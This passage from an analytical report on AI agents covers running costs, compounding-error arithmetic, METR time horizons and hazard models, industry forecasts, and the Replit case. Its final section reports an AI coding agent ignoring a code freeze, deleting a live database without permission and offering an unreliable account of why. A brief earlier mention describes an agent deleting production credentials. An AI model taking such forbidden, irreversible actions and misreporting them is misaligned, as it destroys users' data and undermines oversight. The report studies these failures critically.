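Running an agent also costs money, usually charged to the user's account with the model's supplier, so a limit on the shopping card doesn't cap it. Suppliers charge developers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Because the harness sends the whole prompt back to the model at every turn, the cost grows faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds *k* tokens, the model reads about *kn*²/2 tokens over *n* turns. At 2,000 tokens per turn, that is about 10 million tokens after 100 turns and 40 million after 200. Suppliers usually discount text that the model has recently read, but doubling the length of a task can still far more than double its cost.

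A stuck agent can therefore run up a large bill without buying anything. In an earlier experiment, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol a small app business, $250 in a bank account, a virtual card with $100 on it and unlimited tokens. The agent worked for 24 hours and spent much of that time looking for a way to reach customers. It made 1,129 tool calls and read 320.7 million tokens, about 284,000 per call. The business gained five users and no revenue.

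The agent's cash fell by $99.50, so the limit on the card worked. Yet Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* puts the loss at $447, which is more than all the money the agent had. The difference is presumably the cost of running the model. In the company's test of seven agents, the models also cost more than the transactions, around $2,800 compared with $360, even though almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours.

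Running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year on Vending-Bench cost $810. Running GPT-6 Sol cost $104, and it earned 93% as much. Reported profits often leave out the cost of running the model, as they did in Andon Labs' test with real businesses.

The obvious remedy is a hard spending limit on the model account, separate from the one on the card. An email warning that the budget has run out won't help a user who is asleep. But if a hard limit stops an agent after it has paid for an order and before it has recorded the purchase, the next run may order the same thing again.

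## From March 2025: the argument that small errors compound

Buying eggs online takes an agent dozens of clicks, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the order. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the most quoted version of this worry. According to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*, he said at a Google event that if a model has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps, the 1% compounds like interest until it is random whether the answer is right. Lazzaro quoted the remark in Fortune that week.

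The figure of 5,000 is probably a mishearing. Digitpatrox's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’*, which appears to cover the same event, quotes Hassabis as saying "50-100 steps" and "50/50". Those numbers fit the arithmetic. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of getting every step right is 61% after 50 steps, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100. After 5,000 steps, it is less than one in a billion trillion.

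Hassabis was also talking about something narrower than agents in general. In Digitpatrox's version, the 1% error is in a world model, an AI system's own simulation of how the world will respond to its actions. A system that plans far ahead inside such a simulation cannot notice when the plan has drifted from reality, while an agent that acts one step at a time has a chance to, because it gets a new screenshot or test result after each action.

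The best-known version of the argument about agents came from Utkarsh Kanwat, who had built more than a dozen agent systems for software development and data work. In July 2025 he published *Why I’m Betting Against AI Agents in 2025 (Despite Building Them)*. If each step works 95% of the time, he wrote, five steps in a row succeed 77% of the time and 20 steps succeed 36% of the time. He thought 95% was optimistic for models at the time, and said that live systems need to complete the whole job at least 99.9% of the time. "This isn't a model capability problem," he wrote. "This is mathematical reality." Jacobs brought the post to a wider audience in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*.

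Other people made the same calculation with other numbers. An engineer interviewed by the IEEE Computer Society used a 10% error rate and seven steps, which gives a 48% chance of success. In December 2025, VentureBeat wrote in an article about the AI testing company Patronus AI that a 1% error rate per step leads to a 63% chance of failure by the hundredth step. It credited this to research published earlier that year and said in the headline that agents fail 63% of the time on complex tasks. But 63% is just 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, the result for any hundred-step process with a 1% error rate per step, so it is not evidence that agents have that error rate.

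### What the formula assumes

Suppose an agent gets the first step right with probability *p*. If it then gets the second step right with the same probability, it gets both right with probability *p* × *p*. If the same holds for every later step, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ.

The chance of success falls quickly as *n* grows, but rises quickly as *p* improves. When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to one half is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%. So the formula supports the critics unless error rates keep falling, in which case it supports the optimists. Kanwat was wrong to say that model capability isn't a factor, since *p* is a measure of capability.

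The formula also rests on some fairly strong assumptions, including that the steps are independent and have the same chance of error. In practice errors cluster, because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. If an agent never errs on half of all tasks and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half, its average is 95% per step, as in Kanwat's example, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Clustering can also make long tasks turn out worse than *p*ⁿ, if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

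The formula also assumes that every step is necessary. An agent looking for a login bug may open several irrelevant files and lose only a few seconds on each. If only eight of the 20 steps have to go right, a 95% success rate per step gives a 66% chance of completing the task.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the agent never recovers from a mistake. A coding agent that introduces an error will often see a test fail, read the message and fix the line. If an agent makes errors on 5% of steps but repairs 90% of them, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error. The effective success rate per step is then 99.5%, and a 20-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

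| Share of errors repaired | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

*All rows take a 95% chance of getting each step right at the first attempt.*

These figures are a little generous, because repairs take extra steps and can introduce errors of their own. How much an agent can repair also depends on the work. Software comes with automated tests, but a shopping agent has no similar way to check whether it has misread "cheapest", and even a very capable agent can't fix a mistake it doesn't detect.

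Kanwat relied on recovery himself. According to Jacobs, Kanwat's agent for managing servers breaks each job into three to five steps that someone can check separately, with a point to roll back to and a person's confirmation along the way. His prediction was about agents without such checks. Without recovery, his target of completing 99.9% of 20-step tasks would allow an agent only about one error in 20,000 steps.

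Agents now routinely take more steps than the quoted error rates would seem to allow. A simulated year on Vending-Bench takes at least 3,000 messages, and at 95% accuracy per step the chance of finishing without an error would be effectively zero. Yet the best models make a good profit. They surely make errors, but overpaying one supplier doesn't end the run. In much real work, too, mistakes lower the quality of the result without ruining it.

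It is also unclear what counts as a step, which could be one click, one tool call or a whole subtask. If a subtask takes 20 clicks, 95% reliability per subtask requires about 99.7% per click. The 95% and 99% figures were round numbers chosen for illustration, and the conclusions depend heavily on which one is used.

### Experiments on long runs of steps

Sinha, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to argue for optimism. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that a model can finish half the time, from 69 steps to about 138. The improvement looks tiny on a test of short questions, so someone who watches only that test might conclude that progress has stalled.

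The researchers also tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long run. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. Small models that were almost perfect at the start became inaccurate after a while, and larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns.

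Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*. Part of the cause was the growing length of the text. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and found that a model was more likely to make a mistake when the record contained mistakes. Making the model larger did not fix this. Models that reason before they answer did not have the problem, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Adding up numbers from a list is far simpler than working in somebody's email account, so the step counts are weak evidence about office work. Still, the experiment suggests that the worst kind of compounding, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, was a feature of particular models more than of agents in general.

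Another approach is to accept that models make errors and build a system that removes them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. Their system solved the 20-disc version, whose shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, it made several fresh calls to the model, giving each call only the information needed for that move, until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong.

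Voting works so well because the chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially as the lead required to win grows. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time and only one wrong answer is possible. If an answer needs a lead of *m* votes to win, the odds of the wrong answer winning are (0.01/0.99)ᵐ. With a lead of three, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 34%. With a lead of four, it is about 99%. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

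The Tower of Hanoi suits this treatment unusually well because each move has one correct answer, the rule for finding it is known in advance, and the votes are easy to compare. A request such as "clean up old branches" has none of these properties. Voting also depends on the calls making different mistakes. If they all misread the request in the same way, they will agree on the wrong action. The AI manager in Anthropic's shop had a similar problem, since it shared the blind spots of the agent it was supervising.

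### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person with the relevant skills, rather than by the number of steps. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

To find an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals who average about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. It averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The result measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually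 finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In the early results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In an update with more tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period and 131 days from 2023 on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure isn't strictly comparable with the 59 minutes because it came from new, harder tasks. METR needed these because it considered the old tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

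Horizons would not have grown like this if compounding were the fixed barrier that Kanwat described. Agents can now do software tasks in one go that would have required many separate requests in early 2025. But a 50% horizon is a poor guide for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised, since few people would accept failure half the time. They need to know the length of task that the agent can complete 90% or 99% of the time.

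### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed modeling agents' success rates with survival analysis, the mathematics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute a human would need to do the task.

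This is the *p*ⁿ argument with minutes in place of steps. If the hazard rate is *h* per minute, the chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is e^(−*ht*). How the task is divided into steps no longer matters, so a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks that all have to succeed. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of completing it, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

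Success therefore declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Horizons at other success rates follow from it. Write *T*ₚ for the length of task that an agent completes with probability *p*. Then e^(−*hT*ₚ) = *p*, so *T*ₚ = −ln(*p*)/*h*. At 50% this is *T*₅₀ = −ln(0.5)/*h*. Dividing one by the other removes *h*:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives about 8.7 hours at 80%, 4.1 hours at 90%, 23 minutes at 99% and a little over two minutes at 99.9%.

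These figures are the model's predictions, not measurements. METR also estimates 80% horizons, so the formula can be checked against them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it predicts 19 minutes, while Ord gives METR's estimate as 15, a difference he considered within the margin of error. If the newest models had the same ratio of 80% to 50% horizon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of just under seven hours, so the formula's predictions may be somewhat too high.

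METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If a set-up mistake makes one task in 50 impossible, no agent can score 99%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at a similar pace to each other.

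On that expectation, agents will later do reliably what they can now do half the time. Ord calculated that, with the seven-month doubling time, the 90% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, these delays shrink to about 10 months and 22 months. That is much shorter than critics had in mind in 2025, although it depends on both the trend and the model holding.

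Even the 50% figure is less certain than it looks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28–47%.

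The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and the instructions include what the agent needs to know. A person who already knows the project would often be faster than METR's testers, who come to each task fresh. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the METR scale with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own research work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated to the METR scale from models' scores on other benchmarks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The gap partly reflects the method of extrapolation, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A horizon of "27 hours" probably doesn't mean that an agent can do three days of an employee's work.

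### Does the hazard rate stay constant?

Ord offered the constant hazard rate as a rough description and noticed a sign that people don't follow it. The human testers completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at recovering from mistakes, or the figure may have combined strong and weak testers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the success on long tasks.

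In 2026 other analysts fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which has an extra number for its shape. The hazard is constant if that number is 1, falls as the task goes on if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a shape of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord then changed his mind and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard declines as they go.

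If the 50% point is fixed, a declining hazard gives an agent a better chance on long tasks than a constant hazard would, but a worse chance on short ones, because a lower hazard later on means a higher one at the start. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, a constant hazard gives a 25% chance of success on a 54-hour task, while a declining hazard with a shape of 0.6 gives 35%.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.9 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
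|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 2 seconds |

*Model outputs for a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The two shapes are the ends of Hamilton's range for the best models, which came from earlier models with shorter horizons.*

The curves roughly agree at 80% reliability, where METR has data, but differ enormously at 99% and above, where it has none. So a claim that an agent is, or can't be, 99.9% reliable on tasks up to some length depends mostly on which curve is chosen.

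Zhao then showed that the data behind these fits were not enough to determine how the hazard changes during a task. A success curve can flatten because the hazard falls as the agent works through each task, or because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. The agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, an agent with that success rate would complete 28% of four-hour tasks. This agent completes 45%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind. Someone who saw only the combined curve would think the hazard was falling.

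Zhao proved that this problem applies generally to the curves analysts had been using. A Weibull fit with a shape below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. More tasks or better measurements of human time would not help distinguish these cases, because they all produce the same curve.

Running the agent more than once on the same task does help. If the hazard within a task is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a two-hour task as once on a four-hour task of the same kind. In the example above, both rates are 45%. If two successes on two-hour tasks are more common than one success on four-hour tasks, the hazard within tasks must be rising on average. This reasoning assumes that the runs are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard kinds as short ones.

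METR's data contain such repeated runs, and their outcomes match more often than they would under a constant hazard. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every such task were a coin flip, six runs would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

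For five leading models in METR's original data, Zhao could reject a constant or falling hazard, which points the opposite way from Ord's revision. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao notes that the hazard may really rise as an agent gets deeper into a task, perhaps because its prompt fills up or its earlier errors mislead it. But human time may also be a loose measure of difficulty for an AI model, which would make repeated runs agree for a different reason. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart. Sinha and colleagues did something close to this with their running totals, but it is hard to do with a software project.

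### Failing a task and doing damage

In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus argues that a task with many steps gives an unreliable model many chances for error, that these errors eventually make it fail, and that the result is sometimes catastrophic. The compounding of small errors supports the claim about eventual failure reasonably well, but it can't be used to estimate how often a failed task will be a catastrophe.

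In METR's tests, an agent fails if its work doesn't pass the check at the end. It may have run out of time, given up or produced a wrong number, and none of these damages anything outside the test. Even in OpenAI's test of Operator's model, only five of the 13 errors were hard to undo or possibly severe. An agent with a 23-minute horizon at 99% could therefore have far less than a 1% chance of wrecking something every 23 minutes.

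An agent could also be more dangerous than its success rate suggests, because it can complete a task and do damage along the way. The agent that deleted the production credentials while tidying a folder for Qu and colleagues still passed its check. A model with a longer time horizon might do the same thing faster.

Correcting errors helps an agent complete tasks more than it helps it avoid damage, because some errors can't be undone. An agent can rewrite a bad line of code, but it can't restore a deleted table that has no backup, even if it notices the mistake immediately. Suppose that one in 50 errors made by Kanwat's agent, which has a 5% error rate, is a deletion of this kind. Repairing 90% of the other errors would raise its success rate over 20 steps from 36% to about 89%, but wouldn't prevent any of the deletions.

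Limiting destructive actions is therefore a separate job from improving success rates, and Kanwat treated it as one when he built his own agents. His database agent writes the queries, while ordinary software handles time limits, logging and reversing failed changes. The agent has to ask for confirmation before it runs any command that would destroy data.

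## From June 2025: forecasts that agent projects will fail, and the charge of agent-washing

On 25 June 2025 Gartner, a technology advisory firm, forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027. Gartner (2025) cited rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls as the causes.

Only the last of these concerns permissions. A company that drops an agent because it costs too much to run does not learn whether the agent would have deleted a database. Gartner also described most projects at the time as early experiments, and warned that companies misled by hype could stall before putting them into production, so many of the cancelled agents would never have had access to a live system.

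Some retellings omitted or changed these details. The Cyprus Mail listed cost and unclear value as the causes but left out risk controls. Sbeglia Nin's headline in RCR Wireless described the projects as ones that would "fail" rather than be canceled. Cancellation doesn't necessarily mean failure, since a company may cancel a project that works or keep paying for one that doesn't.

Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma made one claim close to the critics' own, that current models lacked the maturity to achieve complex business goals by themselves or to follow nuanced instructions over time. That was a reasonable description of models in mid-2025, but it quickly became outdated. The forecast is less outdated, because a better model can still be expensive, badly supervised or used for something unnecessary.

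### The poll and the forecasts for 2028

Gartner published the forecast with a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all. The other 31% were waiting or unsure.

The poll can't be the evidence behind the 40% forecast, because Gartner asked about investment and nobody reported a cancelled project. The respondents were webinar attendees, who are not a random sample of companies. In the press release, Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at 40% and refers clients to a separate report. Anyone who isn't a client can only treat the number as an informed guess by analysts who talk to a lot of buyers.

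The same release contains two forecasts that critics seldom quote. Gartner predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024, and that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI, up from less than 1%. Two months later, Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026, a higher share two years sooner. It may have been using a looser definition the second time, but the change suggests that none of these percentages is very precise.

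Many agent projects can be cancelled while the use of agents becomes widespread, just as most new restaurants could close within a few years while people ate out more than ever. Gartner called agents a leap forward, so quoting only the 40% figure gives the wrong impression that it expected them to go away.

### Agent-washing

Gartner blamed part of the hype on agent-washing, which means selling chatbots, assistants or scripted automation as AI agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real".

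The release doesn't list the 130 vendors or give a test that they had to pass. This matters because no sharp line separates an assistant from an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the range with five levels, and a vendor whose product picks one tool from a menu could count as either. "Thousands" is also vague, since 130 vendors would be 6.5% of 2,000 but 1.6% of 8,000. ITPro then changed the estimate to 130 products, though one vendor can sell dozens.

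In May 2026, Gartner came closer to publishing a test, though only for supply chain planning software (Gartner, 2026). It said that truly autonomous planning would mean the software generates the plans, selects the best one and carries it out without human intervention. Most products didn't do this, and Gartner thought that vendors promising it before 2027 were exaggerating. This standard covers one market and is stricter than most definitions of an agent. It would also exclude a capable agent that asks a person to approve each large order, as security agencies recommend.

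Suppose a furniture shop buys a "returns agent" for its website. The chat program looks for keywords, asks for an order number and issues a refund if the order is less than 30 days old. A programmer wrote every path in advance, and no model decides anything.

Thirty-one days after ordering, a customer writes that a wardrobe has just arrived with a cracked mirror. The script checks the order date and refuses a refund. Another customer writes, "I don't want to return the table, I only need the missing screw." The script finds the word "return" and refunds the table. The shop had trusted the product to understand its customers and had moved the staff who used to read these messages to other work.

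The label can also make a buyer trust real agents too much. The script stays within its rules for six months, so the shop concludes that agents are safe with its refund account. The supplier then replaces the script with a language model and keeps the product's name. The login that the script used for refunds may also allow price changes and exports of customer records, which the new agent can request even though the script never could.

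A buyer can check a script by reading its rules, but needs to test an agent and limit its login to refunds. A shop that doesn't know which it has bought will probably do the wrong check or none.

Agent-washing also makes the cancellation forecast harder to interpret. If most products sold as agents are relabelled chatbots, many of the cancelled "agentic AI projects" will be chatbot projects, and their failure will be weak evidence about agents.

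### The "95%" claim

That summer, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The press soon reported this as 95% of AI pilots failing. The researchers had reviewed more than 300 publicly described projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

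The 5% success figure is for specialised business tools. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never piloted one. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. For general tools such as ChatGPT, the report's figure for successful use was about 40% of organisations.

Critics also objected that the sample was small and not random, and that the researchers relied more on what people told them than on company accounts. A tool that saved employees an hour a day might not show up in profits within the few months the researchers allowed. NANDA also builds infrastructure for networks of agents, so it had an interest in the conclusion that existing tools fell short.

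The 95% figure is an odd argument against agents. The report covered generative AI in general, attributed failures largely to tools that don't remember or learn, and recommended more agent-like systems as the remedy.

### How many companies use agents

Gartner kept surveying companies after its forecast, and the results appear contradictory because the questions differed. The table includes surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), and by Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses.

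| Share | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 360 IT application leaders, mid-2025 (Gartner) | Piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent |
| 17% | Technology executives, for 2026 (Gartner) | Agents deployed |
| 62% | Leaders of AI customer communications, early 2026 (Sinch) | An agent live with customers |
| 40% | People at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, mid-2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Scaling agents in at least one part of the business |

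A company with a single pilot counts in the first row but not in the second. Agents also spread unevenly. McKinsey's figure for large companies rose from 27% a year earlier, but for smaller companies it stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that in McKinsey's sample of 1,719, no business function had more than 12% of respondents scaling agents.

In the mid-2025 survey, only 15% of the IT leaders were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight. Most companies were already doing roughly what the critics asked, which makes it harder to blame cancelled projects on excessive autonomy.

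In October 2025 Gartner reported that 45% of marketing technology leaders who had agents in pilots or production thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. This fits the charge of agent-washing, but half of the leaders also said their own organisations were not technically ready for agents.

A Gartner analyst repeated the company's forecast at a conference in Japan on 26 August 2026, as DIGITAL X reported in *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止* (2026). That autumn Gartner made a narrower forecast that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon agentic AI that a vendor's own engineers built for them on site. The Ukrainian technology site Компьютерное Обозрение gives the main reasons as rising costs and companies' inability to develop the systems after the contract ends, neither of which involves an agent misbehaving.

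Gartner also predicts that by 2028 companies will trace 25% of their security breaches to the abuse of AI agents, according to 钛媒体's November 2026 article *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势*. Because this prediction concerns access, critics of agents' permissions would do better to quote it than the 40% figure, though both are forecasts.

### The 74% of companies that rolled back an agent

In May 2026 Sinch announced that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a live customer communications agent because of a governance failure. These shutdowns and rollbacks are much closer to the critics' concern than cancelled pilots are, because the agents were already dealing with customers.

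Sinch commissioned and paid for the survey. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) says that an outside panel supplied the 2,527 respondents, all senior staff responsible for AI communications at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The survey screened out companies that neither used nor planned to use AI for this purpose, so the results don't describe enterprises in general.

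The 74% figure may not describe all the companies in the survey. The announcement applies it to "enterprises", but Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) applies it to those that had already put an agent into service. If those are the 62% with live agents, the share of all respondents is about 46%.

The question was whether a company had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent, so a company that returned to the previous week's version after one bad afternoon counts the same as one that gave up on agents. Companies with more agents are also more likely to answer yes. If every company had run five agents, and each agent independently had a 24% chance of a rollback, about 75% of companies would have rolled back at least one.

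Leaked personal or customer data was the reason given by 31% of respondents, false statements or risk to the brand by 21%, and the lack of a record of what the agent had done by 17%. An agent can only leak data that it can read, so leaks depend partly on its permissions. A more accurate model would help most with the false statements.

The rate was higher, at 81%, among companies that called their safeguards fully mature. Sinch suggests that these companies notice failures that others miss. That is plausible, but they may also have run more agents for longer. In *The rollback rate is the wrong metric*, Grosch goes further and treats a rollback as a sign of health, because someone detected the failure and contained it. Grosch works for Sinch, but is right that a company is safer if it can shut an agent down quickly. Even then, customers' data may leak before the shutdown.

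Sinch concludes that companies need better communications infrastructure, which it sells. The cover of *The AI Production Paradox*, its brochure for European customers, reads "The problem isn't your AI. It's your comms infrastructure." Sinch's commercial interest doesn't make the survey answers false, and 98% of respondents said they were increasing their investment anyway.

### Spending and returns

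In May 2026 Gartner estimated worldwide AI spending that year at about $2.6 trillion, more than half of it on infrastructure such as servers and chips. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026) describes a July update that forecasts spending on agentic AI built into business software to rise from $88.2 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2030. Agents that work across several vendors' software account for only $347 million in 2026. The overall total overstates what customers spend because it counts a chip once by itself and again as part of a server.

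John-David Lovelock of Gartner said in January 2026 that companies would mostly get AI from their existing software suppliers that year instead of starting ambitious new projects, according to Kaohoon International's *Gartner Expects Worldwide AI Spending to Total $2.5 Trillion in 2026*. An agent that arrives in a software update may never be a "project" that anyone can cancel, so the cancellation forecast may not cover it. It may also start with whatever access the software already had.

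The best evidence against these pessimistic forecasts comes from BCG, another consulting firm. BCG's *AI Is Starting to Pay Off* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that almost 50% of companies now generate value with AI. Gibson (2026), in *AI is changing enterprises, and already driving value*, rounds this up to "more than half" and adds that the share of companies BCG classes as laggards fell from 71% in 2024 to 51%. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from good news, much as Sinch benefits from bad news about its customers' infrastructure. McKinsey, which sells similar advice, found no such improvement. In its survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before.

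BCG's figures also support the part of the warning about inadequate risk controls. BCG lists six controls that a company needs before letting agents act on their own, including limits on data access, human involvement and a way to shut the agent off. Gibson reports that only 5% of companies have these controls in place, while 42% expect to run autonomous agents within a few years.

### What would count as the forecast coming true

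Gartner's deadline is more than a year away, and its release doesn't define "project" or "cancellation". A company might end a pilot on schedule because it has learned what it wanted to know. It might also scrap an agent it built because a better one came with its accounting software. Both could count as cancellations, even though the second would be a success for agents.

Company surveys cannot show whether the forecasts are right either. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. But that figure counts a firm that dropped only one project out of 20, and it covers all kinds of AI, not just agents.

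Ordinary technology projects often disappoint too. In October 2024 Gartner reported that only 48% of digital initiatives met or exceeded their business targets, based on a survey of more than 3,100 technology executives and 1,100 other executives. Missing a target is less serious than being cancelled, so this figure can't be compared directly with the forecast 40% cancellation rate for agent projects. Still, a rate that high would not be very surprising for early experiments with a new technology, and it wouldn't show that agents are worse than other software.

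A fair test of the forecast would list the projects under way in mid-2025 in which a model really chose its own actions, count how many had ended by December 2027 without being put into use or replaced by a better agent, and compare them with ordinary software projects of similar size. Nobody seems to be collecting the data for this. The forecast will probably come true if the count includes every abandoned pilot and relabelled chatbot.

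Even a strict count would be weak evidence about permissions unless it recorded why each project ended. If a company withdraws an agent after a data leak, that is evidence that the agent's access was too broad, but a withdrawal over cost is not.

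## July 2025: the Replit database deletion and how critics read it

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin spent 12 days building an app with Replit's coding agent and posted about it on X as he went. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies. He was vibe coding, which means describing software in ordinary language and leaving the programming to a model. Partway through, the agent deleted the app's database. The case became the standard example of why agents should not have access to live systems, though many retellings misreport how it ended.

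### From the first prototype to the rollback

Lemkin began around 10 July and had a prototype within hours. A week later he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to a Register article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan.

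Lemkin had also told the agent to stop changing things. Its standing instructions, in a file called replit.md, were to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. By Lemkin's account, the agent had been ignoring such freezes before the deletion. In a post of 18 July, embedded in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages the day before, "And then — it deleted our production database." The freeze therefore can't have covered all of that day.

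The only explanation of the deletion came from the agent. It wrote that the database had appeared empty, that it "panicked", and that it ran the command "npm run db:push" without permission, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. A command with that name normally changes a database's structure to match the project's code, and can remove whole tables. But if the database already looked empty, something had probably gone wrong before the command ran, and the agent's account does not explain what. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He did not endorse the agent's account of why, and he promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened, NDTV reported.

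The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, these counts come from the agent's own report of the deletion, and Lemkin's company later repeated them. The data was real, but Lemkin described the app as a demo. heise also reports that he lost about 100 hours of work, which appears to be roughly the time he had spent on the whole project. He recovered most of the work.

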